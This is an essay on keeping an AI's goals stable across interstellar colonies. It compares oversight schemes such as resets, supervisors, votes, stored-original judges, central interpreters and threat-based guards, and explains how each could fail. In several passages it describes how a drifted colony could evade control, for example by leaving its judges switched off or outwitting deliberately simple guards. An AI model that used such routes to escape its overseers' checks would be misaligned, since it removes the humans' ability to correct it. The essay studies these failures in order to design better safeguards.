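| 2 or more | 100% | 50% |

The locust has an advantage only when little is left to win. Early in an expansion, with billions of galaxies ahead, an AI that cared about the distant future would have good reason to burn as much as the locust does. It would hold back only near the end and lose only some of the last territory. This toy model leaves out distance and time, but it suggests that goals about the distant future are much safer in a race than goals about the present.

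Neither of Hanson's papers estimates how much the race would waste. Physics limits how much speed a probe can gain, even from burning a galaxy's resources. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes 3.5 times as much energy and makes it only 0.9% faster. Going to 99.99% takes another 3.3 times as much energy for a gain of 0.09%. No rival, however wasteful, can fly more than about 0.1% faster than a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light. A rival could still burn resources on launching more probes or building new ones more quickly, so the limit on speed doesn't rule out a very wasteful race.

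### The edge and the interior

Frontier selection acts only at the edge of an expansion, because farther in there are no new stars to settle. In a flat disc like the Galaxy, once an expansion has a radius of 10,000 light-years, only 2% of the settled stars are within 100 light-years of the edge.

Ecologists distinguish between r-selection, which favours fast reproduction and many offspring, and K-selection, which favours doing well in a crowd. K stands for carrying capacity, the number of individuals a place can support. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) calls self-replicating probes the best r-strategists for interstellar expansion. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* explains that carrying capacity does not limit them because a star system contains far more material than a probe needs to copy itself. That is true of the first probe to arrive, but if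 its descendants keep multiplying there, material eventually runs short. The lineages that do best will then be those that last longest, waste least or defend themselves well. They might also be predators, as in the model by Chen and colleagues.

Every star in the interior was once at the edge, however, so its first settlers came from a lineage that was winning the race. In Hanson's analysis, if all colonists cared only about the race, they would leave behind wreckage and empty colonies. But a lineage can remain competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers who stay put. Since Hanson assumes that conquering a developed oasis is not worth the resources it takes, these settlers could hold theirs indefinitely. The interior would then belong to the lineages that had kept up with the front and left people or machines behind.

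In the example of colonies that double every 10 years, suppose each colony leaves a thousandth of its resources to settlers when it launches. It has to stay about five days longer to make up the difference, which puts its lineage only about one light-year behind after 10,000 light-years. The settlers start with roughly as much as a newly landed seed, so within a century they have rebuilt the colony to its full size and can begin work on the AI's original goal.

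Hanson thinks that selection against leaving settlers behind would be weak, so the settlers' behaviour would be somewhat arbitrary. An AI planning its probes in advance can therefore choose the behaviour that selection doesn't determine, as long as its instructions survive the copying.

The effect of selection also depends on how much goals drift. Without drift, selection could only act on differences among the lineages that set out at the beginning, so the interior would be about as keen on expansion as the keenest of them, but no keener. If goals drifted a great deal, selection could favour much more extreme racers at the edge, but goals at the settled stars would also drift and face different pressures. Selection also couldn't be equally intense everywhere, because a lineage can't spend the same resources on both racing outward and fighting its neighbours.

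### Selection inside a singleton

Bostrom assumes that a singleton can stop selection within its borders because it has no outside rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a singleton would still face selection pressure, because it would have to repair itself, watch for threats it could not fully predict and "police its own descendants". According to the post, the most successful systems are likely to value intelligence for its own sake. A system with a narrow goal such as making paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip after every ontological crisis, extra work that a rival simply seeking more capability avoids.

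The storage calculation leaves out this burden, but a probe could postpone it too, by storing the original definition and translating it after the race. The argument about singletons also confuses difficulty with selection. Difficult problems give an AI a reason to become more intelligent, but they don't by themselves give it a new goal. Selection requires parts that differ and a way for some to gain at the expense of the rest.

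On a single planet, the centre could control that second requirement by giving more computers and energy to the parts that served its goal best, so that the most faithful parts also grew fastest. It can't do this across light-years, because a distant part gets its resources from local rock and starlight. A part that grows faster has more resources for launching probes, whether or not the centre approves. The post's warning therefore applies most strongly to the parts that the centre can't supply or supervise, and even there it depends on whether their goals begin to differ.

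### How likely is such a race?

Frontier selection can erase an AI's goal only if four conditions are all met. Probes must be able to cross interstellar space and copy themselves, which nobody has demonstrated. Some lineages must keep expanding for a very long time, their goals must vary, and nothing must coordinate them. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but Hanson's own estimate was also modest. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

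He also assumed that seeds could not reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. If they can, an AI could settle the Galaxy in one or two hops, leaving too few generations for small advantages to add up. Making such long voyages seems the easiest way to avoid the problem within a galaxy. It would be harder between distant galaxies, where a single flight might have to last billions of years.

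Speed may not be the only trait that selection favours. An expanding lineage might eventually meet another. If fighting would leave both worse off than sharing, lineages that could make and keep agreements might go on spreading while those built only for speed got stuck in a war. Keeping an agreement for millions of years requires stable goals, so selection would then favour probes that resisted goal drift. This argument is as speculative as the wildfire scenario, and humanity, the only civilization we can study, has not yet sent a probe to another star.

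## How could a goal be enforced across light-years?

Even if a goal is copied accurately to a distant part of an AI, learning, redesign or competition can later change it. The schemes for preventing this differ mainly in how much they rely on the centre, and the difference is clearest when they are compared on the same problem.

Suppose an AI wants to learn as much as it can about the universe without harming any living thing, and has a colony 50 light-years away. Its orders take 50 years to arrive, and the colony waits a century for an answer to any question. The colony wants to mine a moon for metal, but finds droplets of chemicals there that grow, divide and pass on some of their composition. Its instructions don't specify whether such things count as alive. A colony that had come to want metal for its own sake might decide that they don't, but so might a colony that still held the original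 goal and had studied the droplets for 30 years. A good enforcement scheme would tell these two colonies apart, or at least delay the mining until the answer was clear.

### Resets and supervisors

Forethought's essay on lock-in contains the fullest set of proposals. They share the principle that, to guard against drift, an institution should give as little power as possible to minds that have learned a lot.

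The simplest method is a reset. Software can return to an earlier version at any time, so the colony could restore its mining robots to a thoroughly tested state every night. Each robot would then have only a day to drift from its goal. Testing would also be easier, because testers would only have to simulate what might happen to a robot in one day.

Resets don't suit work that needs a long memory. The colony's chemist can't study the droplets for 30 years if it forgets them every night. For such research, Forethought suggests having copies that have spent far less time on the subject supervise the work, with each new insight or design requiring their approval. They might not follow all of the chemist's reasoning, but they could still block a catastrophic plan, such as melting the moon while the chemist was unsure what the droplets were.

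Supervision gets harder as the chemist learns more. A supervisor that studied enough to judge the chemist's theory would risk the same drift, while one that didn't would have to reject many good ideas along with the bad ones. The colony would probably end up safe but overcautious.

The colony could also keep testing the chemist's loyalty by putting copies of it through simulated crises. Forethought points out that testers at least as capable as the mind they are testing should notice any clue that would give the test away. But some situations, including 30 years of research, are too demanding to simulate, and a disloyal mind could behave well until it met one. Forethought proposes supervising the mind closely whenever something unprecedented happens, and reading its internal computations. A supervisor could then detect a change of goal without being exposed to the argument that caused it.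 Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AI that is transparent enough for this, though no law of physics guarantees that the engineering will succeed.

### Votes and fresh judges

If drift is random, a colony can guard against it by having copies vote. Forethought proposes having many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, with the institution following the majority. If 11 copies vote on the droplets and each has a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that six or more have drifted is about 0.03%. As with stored data, though, voting doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share.

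For the hardest cases, Forethought would bring back the original. The institution stores its goal as one or more complete minds, which can think about situations that no list of rules foresaw. In the colony, the procedure might go like this:

1. The colony starts 20 copies of the original mind from storage, where error correction has protected it since launch.
2. It gives each copy a different summary of the evidence about the droplets, with the arguments in a different order.
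3. The copies say which summaries they consider fair, and the colony briefs further copies accordingly.
4. All the copies compare their conclusions and discuss them.
5. If they agree, the colony does as they say. If they can't, it chooses something that is certainly not a disaster, such as mining a different moon.

The same judges could assess the chemist. In Forethought's account, one sign of drift is that a short, accurate summary of a mind's plans would convince its less-informed original that the mind had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. The colony could assign some limited AIs to search for such summaries.

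Fresh judges have not had time to drift, but they know only what the colony tells them. A colony that wanted the metal could leave out the experiment in which the droplets repaired themselves. Many summaries help if honest minds write at least some of them. The briefing also gets longer as the world changes. After a million years, the original might need to learn new physics before it could understand the question, and learning it could change what its own concepts mean. Forethought accepts that the procedure would reduce arbitrariness but might not remove it.

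### A central interpreter or local copies of the goal

The colony could instead ask the centre what the goal means. Forethought compares two ways of arranging an institution. Every part can have the full goal and apply it independently, or a central interpreter can decide what the goal means while every other part tries to do what the interpreter would want.

For a complicated goal, Forethought tentatively prefers the central interpreter, as far as the speed of light allows. The interpreter can devote a lot of resources to getting one interpretation right. A part that is unsure will want to ask, whereas a part with its own slightly wrong version of the goal may act on it. Loyalty is also easier to check, because checkers can test separately whether a part predicts the interpreter's rulings accurately and whether it wants to follow them. The first question has a clear answer once the interpreter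 has ruled.

At 50 light-years, the colony would wait at least a century for a ruling on the droplets. It could wait that long if it had another moon to mine, and a century's delay matters little compared with a mistake it could never undo. But if it needed the metal within 10 years, it would have to guess the ruling. A colony 10,000 light-years away would wait at least 20,000 years, so it would be guessing nearly all the time.

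The colony could check its guesses. The centre could broadcast a continuous stream of cases, each with the facts first and the ruling afterwards, and the colony would predict each ruling before reading it. This works at any distance because the colony doesn't have to send anything back. However, the cases would be about problems the centre had met, and the centre may never have seen anything like the droplets.

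Forethought recognizes that a single interpreter is a single point of failure, and suggests having several that settle their disagreements before anyone uses a ruling. They would have to be close together, because interpreters 50 light-years apart would need a century for each exchange of arguments. But then one local disaster or conspiracy could affect them all.

One compromise is to send the colony its own frozen copy of the central interpreter. The colony can then make fast decisions again, but the interpreter becomes a set of local judges. At large enough distances, central interpretation therefore amounts to local judgment, and the parts of the AI agree only as far as their copies of the goal lead them to the same answers.

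Colonies with local judges may develop different habits even if their goals stay the same. Forethought suggests settling these differences, if the colonies meet again, by rules fixed in advance and perfectly preserved, but it gives no example. One such rule might be for both colonies to start fresh copies of the original, compare checksums to confirm that the copies are identical, tell them both sides of the dispute and accept the verdict. This might work well for two faithful colonies that disagreed about droplets. It would help much less if one colony's goal had changed, because that colony would have no reason to accept the verdict unless the other could force it to.

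### Orders that follow the frontier

The centre could set some of a probe's goals after launch and send them by radio. Tipler wanted to send probes new designs this way, and Max Tegmark, in *Our Next Billion Years*, describes a "seed probe" that receives even its first detailed blueprints by radio. A probe could leave with one standing instruction, to obey later orders that travel out behind the frontier, and the centre could spend centuries deciding what those orders should be.

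Whether the orders arrive in time depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If the frontier is D light-years away when the centre sends an order, and advances at a fraction v of the speed of light, the order catches up after D/(1 − v) years. The table uses D = 50 and ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Speed of the frontier (% of light speed) | Years until the order catches up |
|---|---|
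| 1 | 50.5 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 500 |
| 99 | 5,000 |
| 99.9 | 50,000 |

A centre can change its orders fairly easily if its probes are slow. If they are very fast, an order sent a few decades late would reach the frontier only after the probes had crossed a large part of the Galaxy.

Freitas and Merkle discuss two stricter versions for self-replicating machines in general. In the *broadcast architecture*, the machines store no plans and a central computer directs them at each moment, so a machine that loses the signal can't copy itself. In the *vitamin architecture*, the machines depend on an outside supply of some material. Both precautions make sense in a factory but work poorly over 50 light-years. The colony's machines need answers within seconds, so the broadcasts would have to come from a computer inside the colony. The machines would then obey that computer, and the centre would still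 have to worry about the computer's goals. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, also considers switches that cut off central supplies unsuitable for interstellar probes.

In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), the mathematician Martin Barlow proposes a more practical plan for control by message. His probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light and first settle stars within about 20 light-years of Earth. Each colony then sends out more probes, up to 100 light-years at a time. Each new colony reports to the one that launched it and receives updated instructions from there, so no link in the chain is longer than 100 light-years. In a system with complex life, a probe would report what it had found and leave the next decision to Earth.

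Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth would ask "Shall we continue?" If they heard no positive answer for 1,000 years, they would tell all the others to stop building self-replicating probes. Suppose the colony with the droplets is 30 light-years from the parent colony that relays its orders, and the parent is 20 light-years from Earth. If Earth fell silent, its last message would take 20 years to reach the parent, the parent would wait 1,000 years, and the order to stop would take another 30, for a total of 1,050 years. Because the probes are also slow, the frontier in Barlow's model would advance only about 10 light-years in that time.

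Under this rule, a colony that loses contact must stop. Under most other schemes it keeps going, and nobody can restrain it if its goal has changed. The rule's drawback is that a broken antenna could end a mission that was otherwise going well.

The chain also depends on every relay being reliable. A colony on the far side of the Galaxy might be a thousand steps from Earth. If each relay had a 0.1% chance of falsifying an order, only about 37% of such colonies would receive it correctly. Digital signatures, which let a receiver check who wrote a message, would prevent a relay from forging Earth's permission. A relay could still withhold permission, but if every colony followed the silence rule, that would only stop the expansion.

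Barlow warns that a colony which accepts updates becomes more vulnerable to computer viruses and mutations. A signature doesn't help if the centre itself has drifted or a rival has captured it, because its orders would still carry a valid signature. All these plans also need the standing instruction to survive, because a colony that had stopped caring about the centre's goal could receive its orders without obeying them.

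### Limits on the number of generations

Ellery's cap on the number of replication cycles requires no messages. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* relies on this cap, along with error correction, to keep lines of probes from diverging. The cap is modeled on the *telomere*, a stretch of repeated DNA at each end of a chromosome. In human cells, a telomere loses 50 to 200 letters each time the cell divides. After about 50 divisions, it is too short for the cell to keep dividing.

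This counter can fail because cells also have an enzyme, telomerase, that rebuilds telomeres. The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm use it to keep dividing indefinitely, and so do cancers. Ellery concludes that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to this kind of runaway growth. If designers include a legitimate way to reset the counter, a mutant could use it too. The centre could keep the reset for itself and permit more copies only after a satisfactory report, but our colony would then have to wait a century for each renewal.

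Barlow suggests embedding limits on generations deep in the probes' software, and also proposes a limit that relies less on software. After the first million or so star systems, each launch site would send only about 10 probes that could reproduce, and would explore the other stars in its area with simpler probes that lacked the equipment to make copies. This would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. The simpler probes could not reproduce even if damaged code disabled their generation counters.

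Neither measure preserves a goal. The colony could destroy every droplet on the moon without making a single copy of itself.

### Rewards and threats from a distant hub

The methods so far are meant to keep the colony's goal the same. A hub could instead make obedience worthwhile whatever the colony's goal, as empires have done. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) considers how a superintelligent hub might use rewards and threats to hold together an empire of solar systems or galaxies.

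He expects little trade in goods, because an advanced colony could rearrange local matter into anything it needed. Almost the only thing worth sending would be information that takes enormous computation to produce, such as mathematical proofs, scientific answers and designs. The hub could also keep backups of its colonies' minds. In return, the colonies might work on calculations whose results the hub didn't need for thousands or millions of years.

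Delay weakens the hub's power to withdraw these rewards. Suppose they are worth r per year to the colony, and breaking the hub's rules would be worth g per year. News of the breach takes L years to reach the hub, and the rewards already on their way keep arriving for another L. The colony therefore loses nothing for 2L years. If it values each benefit at a fraction δ of what the same benefit would have been worth a year earlier, breaking the rules pays when

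g > r × δ²ᴸ

With δ = 0.99, a colony 50 light-years away would break the rules for a gain worth 37% of the rewards. At 500 light-years, a gain of 0.004% would be enough. A perfectly patient colony has δ = 1, so distance makes no difference to it. This simple model suggests that rewards could keep patient AIs united across a galaxy, provided the colony still needed what the hub sent. That need may not last, because Tegmark expects advanced civilizations to reach the same technological limits eventually, and a colony at those limits would have no use for new designs.

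Threats can work faster because the hub can put them in place in advance. Rome kept troops and loyal officials in its provinces, since an army from the capital would have taken too long to arrive. Tegmark imagines guards that are completely loyal because they are "relatively dumb". For example, the hub could place a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a burnt-out star, near the colony. A white dwarf explodes if its mass exceeds about 1.4 times that of the Sun. A simple AI would check each month that the colony had delivered its quota of proofs or other taxes. If the colony hadn't, the AI would drop enough matter onto the star to make it explode. For a whole galaxy, the hub could threaten to feed the central black hole until its radiation made much of the galaxy uninhabitable.

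The scheme is physically plausible but a poor way to preserve a goal. A guard that only counts proofs can't tell whether the droplets are alive, so the colony could wipe them out and still pass its checks. If the monthly check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the guard would also blow up an obedient colony about once every 83,000 years on average. The colony would meanwhile have thousands of years to outwit a machine that its makers had deliberately kept unintelligent. *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed a superintelligent enforcer, which might judge the droplets correctly and be much harder to fool, but it would have to learn, and its own goal might change as it did so.

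Tegmark leaves open whether cooperation over cosmic distances would be based on mutual benefit or on brutal threats. Physics seems to allow both, and he thinks the outcome would depend on the goals of those involved.

### Who checks the checkers?

Suppose the colony decides to mine the moon at once. The table shows what each scheme would need from the centre and how soon it could intervene.

| Scheme | What it needs from the centre after launch | When it could stop the mining |
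|---|---|---|
| Nightly resets | Nothing | The next night, if only the robots have drifted |
| Supervisors, votes or fresh judges | Nothing | Before it starts |
| Tegmark's guard | Nothing | Never; it could only punish the colony at the next monthly check |
| Limit on generations | Nothing | Never; it restricts only copying |
| Central interpreter | A ruling | Before it starts, if the colony asks and waits at least a century |
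| New orders | An order | A century after the colony reports its plan |
| Withholding rewards | A decision to stop sending them | Perhaps after a century, if the colony still wants them |

If a colony won't wait to hear from the centre, only measures inside the colony can stop it. The centre therefore has to trust the checkers it sent, and they could drift from the goal as well. Adding another layer of checkers doesn't solve this, because that layer would need checking too.

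Forethought's proposals avoid an endless chain by returning to the stored original, which can't drift while it isn't running. But someone has to start it, brief it and carry out its verdict. If the colony's main AI controls the power supply, the archive and the robots, it can leave the original switched off. The designers would have to give the judges their own power, sensors and means of stopping the mine, and have them start automatically on a fixed schedule. Forethought also notes that testers may drift when they see the same information as the mind they are testing. It suggests that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. This works only if some testers stay unaffected and the alarm triggers a reset that the others can't disable.

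Neighbouring colonies could check each other, but from a distance they would see only what the other colony chose to transmit. An inspector from a colony 10 light-years away, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would take a century to arrive. It could discover a past violation or prevent a future one, but it would arrive too late for the droplets.

A shared flaw is worse than a corrupt checker, because every honest checker would miss it. Suppose the original mind's definition of life was slightly wrong and excluded anything without cells. The supervisors would approve the mining, the vote for it would be unanimous, and fresh judges would agree. Resets would restore the mistake each time the colony began to correct it. All these methods compare the colony with its original, so they can't detect errors in the original.

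Some flaws might appear only under particular conditions. For example, a certain argument might persuade any copy that encounters it to abandon its goal. Forethought suggests that an institution build simple AIs to recognize such an argument and keep it away from other AIs. But the first colony to encounter the argument might be persuaded before it could describe it. Even if that colony sent a warning, colonies 50 light-years away might encounter the argument before the warning reached them.

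Identical copies of one mind might all fail together because they share a flaw. Using several different designs would make a shared flaw less likely, but it would also make honest disagreement more likely, since minds that think differently may interpret the same goal differently.

### Is stability over galactic distances feasible?

Forethought argues that settling the Milky Way, and perhaps many more galaxies, is consistent with keeping one set of values, even though the most distant parts could not communicate. Each expedition can stay true to the original values if its own values are stable, and enough error correction can keep them stable over the long times and distances.

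This is convincing as a conditional statement. Distance itself doesn't damage a stored goal, so a colony that can keep its values without help can do so as well at 50,000 light-years as at 50. But it is uncertain whether a colony can keep its values without help. Forethought considers its arguments about preserving information solid, but is less sure about aligning AIs and preventing drift, and says it can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. It is most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because that civilization could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and regards a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

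Keeping a goal fixed is also harder across a galaxy than in a single society. If 100 billion colonies last a billion years each, they total 10²⁰ colony-years. For 99% of them to keep their goal throughout, each colony would have to fail less often than about once in 100 billion years. Expecting no failures at all would require a rate below one per colony in 10²⁰ years. Careful engineering might achieve the first rate if the failures were independent, but it is hard to see what evidence could justify confidence in the second.

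The essay also assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is still open, well enough to give the first AI the intended goal. Otherwise, the safeguards would preserve the wrong goal. Forethought argues that solving an easier version of the problem would be enough. The AIs need only be about as capable as humans, and they can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any unaligned rivals that would outcompete them. Limited capability may be enough in space, as Barlow thinks a probe could manage without human-level judgement and that it might be wise to limit its intelligence. The ban is harder to achieve, since enforcement from home can't protect a colony 50 light-years away against a faster or cleverer rival. The colony would need enough strength of its own.

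An institution can make drift less likely by refusing to learn. Forethought describes an extreme version that halts progress in philosophy, then in technology, and finally all social change, so that its AIs never face a question the original couldn't answer. An institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. It might also have to suppress better AI designs forever, and it could never find out that its original goal was a mistake, so Forethought hopes few institutions would choose this. Some milder measures also raise a moral concern, because constantly resetting minds might harm them if they can suffer.

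If the colony refused to learn, it would leave the moon alone and never study the droplets. This would protect its goal from anything it might discover there, but the goal was to learn about the universe, and the droplets may be the most interesting thing within 50 light-years.

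## What would happen if distant parts did diverge?

Suppose the safeguards fail, and the colony 50 light-years away now wants metal for its own sake, while the centre still wants to learn about the universe without harming any living thing. They might go to war, or keep an armed peace in which each could hurt the other but neither dares to attack first. They might trade, or agree on a compromise that gives each much of what it wants. If they were far enough apart, they might also lose contact for good. We can work out a good deal about their weapons from physics, but we can only guess at their motives.

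### The argument that colonies would fight

Torres (2018), in an article for Nautilus, argued that colonizing space could make human extinction more likely. The argument is about our descendants and goes like this:

1. Colonies adapt to different surroundings and redesign their bodies and minds until they no longer understand each other. One may even doubt that another is conscious, and so see nothing wrong in harming it.
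2. Colonies that can't understand each other can't trust each other. Each arms itself in case of attack, and its neighbours mistake this for preparation to attack them. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, and it can cause a war that nobody wants.
3. On Earth, a government can keep the peace. Between stars, its police would arrive far too late. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and Earth would wait another 20 to hear that it had arrived.
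4. Threats of retaliation would not work either. With billions of species about, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons.
5. A colony therefore has a reason to strike first, without any malice, because a neighbour might attack it one day.

Others share Torres's pessimism. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists several recent writers who expect colonization to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. But Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) points out that the argument, at its most defensible, shows only that nobody could rule out a war, which is much weaker than showing that war is likely. Isolated colonies that share no resources may also have less to fight about than people crowded onto one planet.

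The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković published a sharper reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that beings who design their own descendants would drop these traits. He grants that different goals could still cause conflict, but says conflict need not be violent and thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect war. He also objects that Torres treats all distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours trivial, and delays of years or decades comparable to those that ancient empires faced, especially for long-lived beings. Only delays of millennia or more, he argues, would have the effects that Torres describes. The comparison with empires suits patient minds better than fast ones, which could change a great deal in the decades between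 messages.

### What carries over to copies of an AI

The claim that colonies would stop understanding each other is much weaker for AIs that began as copies. The centre and the colony both have the stored original, so each knows exactly how the other thought at launch. Neither has much reason to doubt that a mind built like its own is conscious. A colony that had redesigned its mind several times would be harder to understand, and Torres's argument would apply to it more fully.

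The absence of police carries over completely unless each colony has an enforcer on board, because no outside enforcer could reach it faster than light. Mistrust carries over too, because the centre knows what its copy was capable of at launch but not what it has built in the last 50 years.

Similarity also gives copies a reason not to attack each other. While two copies reason alike and are in similar positions, either both will attack or neither will, and both would prefer peace. This reason weakens as the copies diverge.

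Ćirković's point about inherited aggression applies even better to an AI, whose ancestors never fought over territory. But an AI that wants as much metal as possible has a reason to take its neighbour's, even if it feels no aggression. Whether it tries will depend on what it would lose by attacking and what it could gain.

### Attack and defence between stars

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a war between two equally advanced civilizations that each control a galaxy. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender. Wiblin, who presented this analysis in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, divides the possible weapons into fast projectiles, lasers and invasion fleets.

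A projectile of mass m moving at speed v carries the energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

If the defender sees the launch from a distance D, its warning time is the projectile's travel time minus the light's:

warning = D/v − D/c

| Speed (% of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (megatons of TNT) | Warning from 50 light-years | Warning from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 450 years | 22.5 million years |
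| 50 | 3.3 | 50 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90 | 28 | 5.6 years | 278,000 years |
| 99 | 131 | 6 months | 25,000 years |
| 99.9 | 459 | 18 days | 2,500 years |

A two-kilogram projectile at 90% of the speed of light would hit with more energy than the largest bomb ever exploded, but the defender only has to make it miss. A push that gave it a sideways speed of 20 centimetres per second, a year before impact, would carry it past a planet the size of Earth. The projectile could steer back, so the two sides would compete over who could push harder. Wiblin expects the defender to win, because the defender sends energy a short way while the attacker has to accelerate mass over an enormous distance. The projectile's speed also makes it vulnerable to dust, which a defender could scatter along the likely routes. Hitting one gram of dust at that speed would release as much energy as 28,000 tons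 of TNT. The main difficulty for the defender would be detecting such a small object in time.

A laser gives no warning. Wiblin imagines every star in a galaxy powering a single beam of 10³⁵ watts, which could blow an Earth-sized planet apart in about a millisecond (he mistakenly gives a few microseconds). However, light can't change course, and an attacker 50 light-years away has to aim with information that will be a century old when the beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that century would be about 3 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. Planets can't dodge like this, so Wiblin advises a cautious civilization to spread itself over billions of moving habitats. An AI could do so more easily than people, because it doesn't need a planet to live on.

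Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that they must bring their braking fuel with them, since nobody at the destination will help them stop. The rocket equation gives the mass a ship needs before braking, compared with the mass that arrives:

starting mass/final mass = e^(v/u)

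Here v is the speed the ship has to lose and u is the speed of its exhaust. With an exhaust at 3% of the speed of light, a ship that brakes from 10% needs 28 kilograms for every kilogram it delivers. Braking from 20% takes about 800. The bright exhaust also points straight at the defender and reveals the attack, for thousands of years if a large fleet is crossing between galaxies. Wiblin thinks an attacker would do better to sneak in a few self-replicating probes and let them build an army there, so a defender would have to watch for such probes constantly.

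In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) disagrees about who would win. Stone argues that, at the limits of technology, a self-replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself to beat it. Stone admits that this is a minority view, and also seems to overlook that the defender could study the probe and redesign its defences, using the industry of a whole star system.

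The defender's advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies because warning times are much shorter. It also depends on the two sides being roughly equal. Millidge makes an exception for young civilizations, which an attacker could destroy with few resources before they had spread out. The centre might therefore want to attack a disloyal colony early, but distance makes that difficult. It would learn of the colony's change of goal after 50 years at the earliest, and a projectile at 90% of the speed of light would take another 56 years to arrive. By then, a colony that doubled its resources every 10 years would have about 1,500 times as many.

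### What could an attacker gain?

Let G be what the attacker gains if it wins completely, p the chance of this, C the cost of the attack and R what it loses to retaliation if it fails. The attack is worthwhile only if

p × G > C + (1 − p) × R

If each side owns one star system, G and R are both 1. Even an attack that used no resources would need a better than even chance of complete success, and one that used up half a star system's resources would need a chance above 75%. Fear of a future attack raises G, since winning would remove the danger, and this is how Torres's colonies could come to strike first. But in this simple model, fear alone isn't enough to justify an attack, which also has to be likely to work.

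Plunder seems a poor motive for an attack. Ćirković points out that an attacker could go to an undefended star instead, and that a huge number of these would remain even if colonists had settled 99% of the Galaxy. He adds that desperate defenders could destroy everything in their system except the star itself.

Dropping material from Earth's orbit into the Sun requires cancelling its orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second. For a mass equal to the Earth's, this would take about 80 days of the Sun's entire energy output, which is a lot but not impossible. A colony that could capture most of its star's light would have time to do this even if the attacker launched projectiles at 99% of the speed of light from 50 light-years away. The attacker would still get the starlight, which may be worth more than the material in the long run.

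This kind of threat deters only an attacker that wants the resources. It wouldn't stop a centre that attacked to save the living droplets, or a colony that wanted a dangerous neighbour gone. Millidge likewise excludes attackers driven by ideology from his conclusion that war would not be worthwhile. The threat is also less believable between AIs whose goals still overlap, because a defender that shared half of the attacker's goals might rather surrender its metal than waste it.

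### Armed peace, trade and compromise

If neither side can be sure of winning, they may settle into an armed peace. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* describes the argument of Janne Korhonen, one of the few people to have studied interstellar strategy, that an attacker who leaves even a few survivors can't count on victory. The survivors could multiply, learn from the attacker's technology and retaliate, and neighbours who saw the attack might join the retaliation to protect themselves. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell expects something similar within the solar system, where every settlement would be vulnerable because a hole in a dome could kill thousands. AIs are less fragile because they don't need air, but they could still hide weapons away from their main settlements to ensure they can retaliate. Torres's worry that a victim might not know who attacked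 it also matters less if there are few colonies and the centre launched them all.

In an armed peace, the two sides can still trade designs, proofs and other information by radio. They could also divide up what they both want, and differences between their goals can make this easier. Suppose the centre and the colony can both reach 1,000 moons, one of which has living droplets. If they fight with equal chances of winning, and the war ruins a fifth of the moons, each can expect to end up with 400. If instead the centre surveys every moon and the colony then mines the lifeless ones, the centre learns about all 1,000 and the colony gets 999. Two copies that each wanted metal for themselves could do no better than take 500 moons each, though that is still better than war.

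Making sure that both sides keep the agreement would be difficult. The colony might melt the living moon anyway, and the centre would find out 50 years later. The two sides could post inspectors in each other's territory, provided each was convinced the inspectors were honest. In a comment on Stone's essay, Ord suggests binding all settlements to a common constitution that would forbid attacks, preparations for attack and improper seizures of territory. This would be easiest to agree on before the first launch, while the copies still had the same goals.

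Another commenter hopes that *acausal trade* could replace communication. Each side would work out what the other wanted and how it would behave, then keep its half of the bargain they would have made if they could talk. Copies would be better at this than strangers. But each would have to predict from decades-old information whether the other would cheat, and Stone doubts that anyone should stake their survival on it.

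### Could one colony destroy all the others?

The main argument of Stone's essay doesn't require a war. Some disasters might spread across the whole Galaxy from a single starting point. One candidate is *vacuum decay*, in which empty space would change into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path, so nobody could see it coming or defend against it. If each of N independent star systems has a chance p of causing such a disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

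1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each of 100 million systems had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting a disaster, a disaster would be almost certain within 10,000 years. Someone might cause one by accident, or on purpose to end suffering they saw no other way to stop. Stone concludes that an extremely powerful system of government would have to be in place before anyone leaves for another star.

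Ord found this argument more robust than those about space wars, and offered a simple model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilization ends only if all the planets destroy themselves in the same century or one destroys them all.

| Settled planets | Chance that civilization ends in a century |
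|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

With Ord's numbers, the first few settlements make civilization much safer, and each one after the sixth adds to the danger. Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the risk would also fall and then rise for a wide range of other values.

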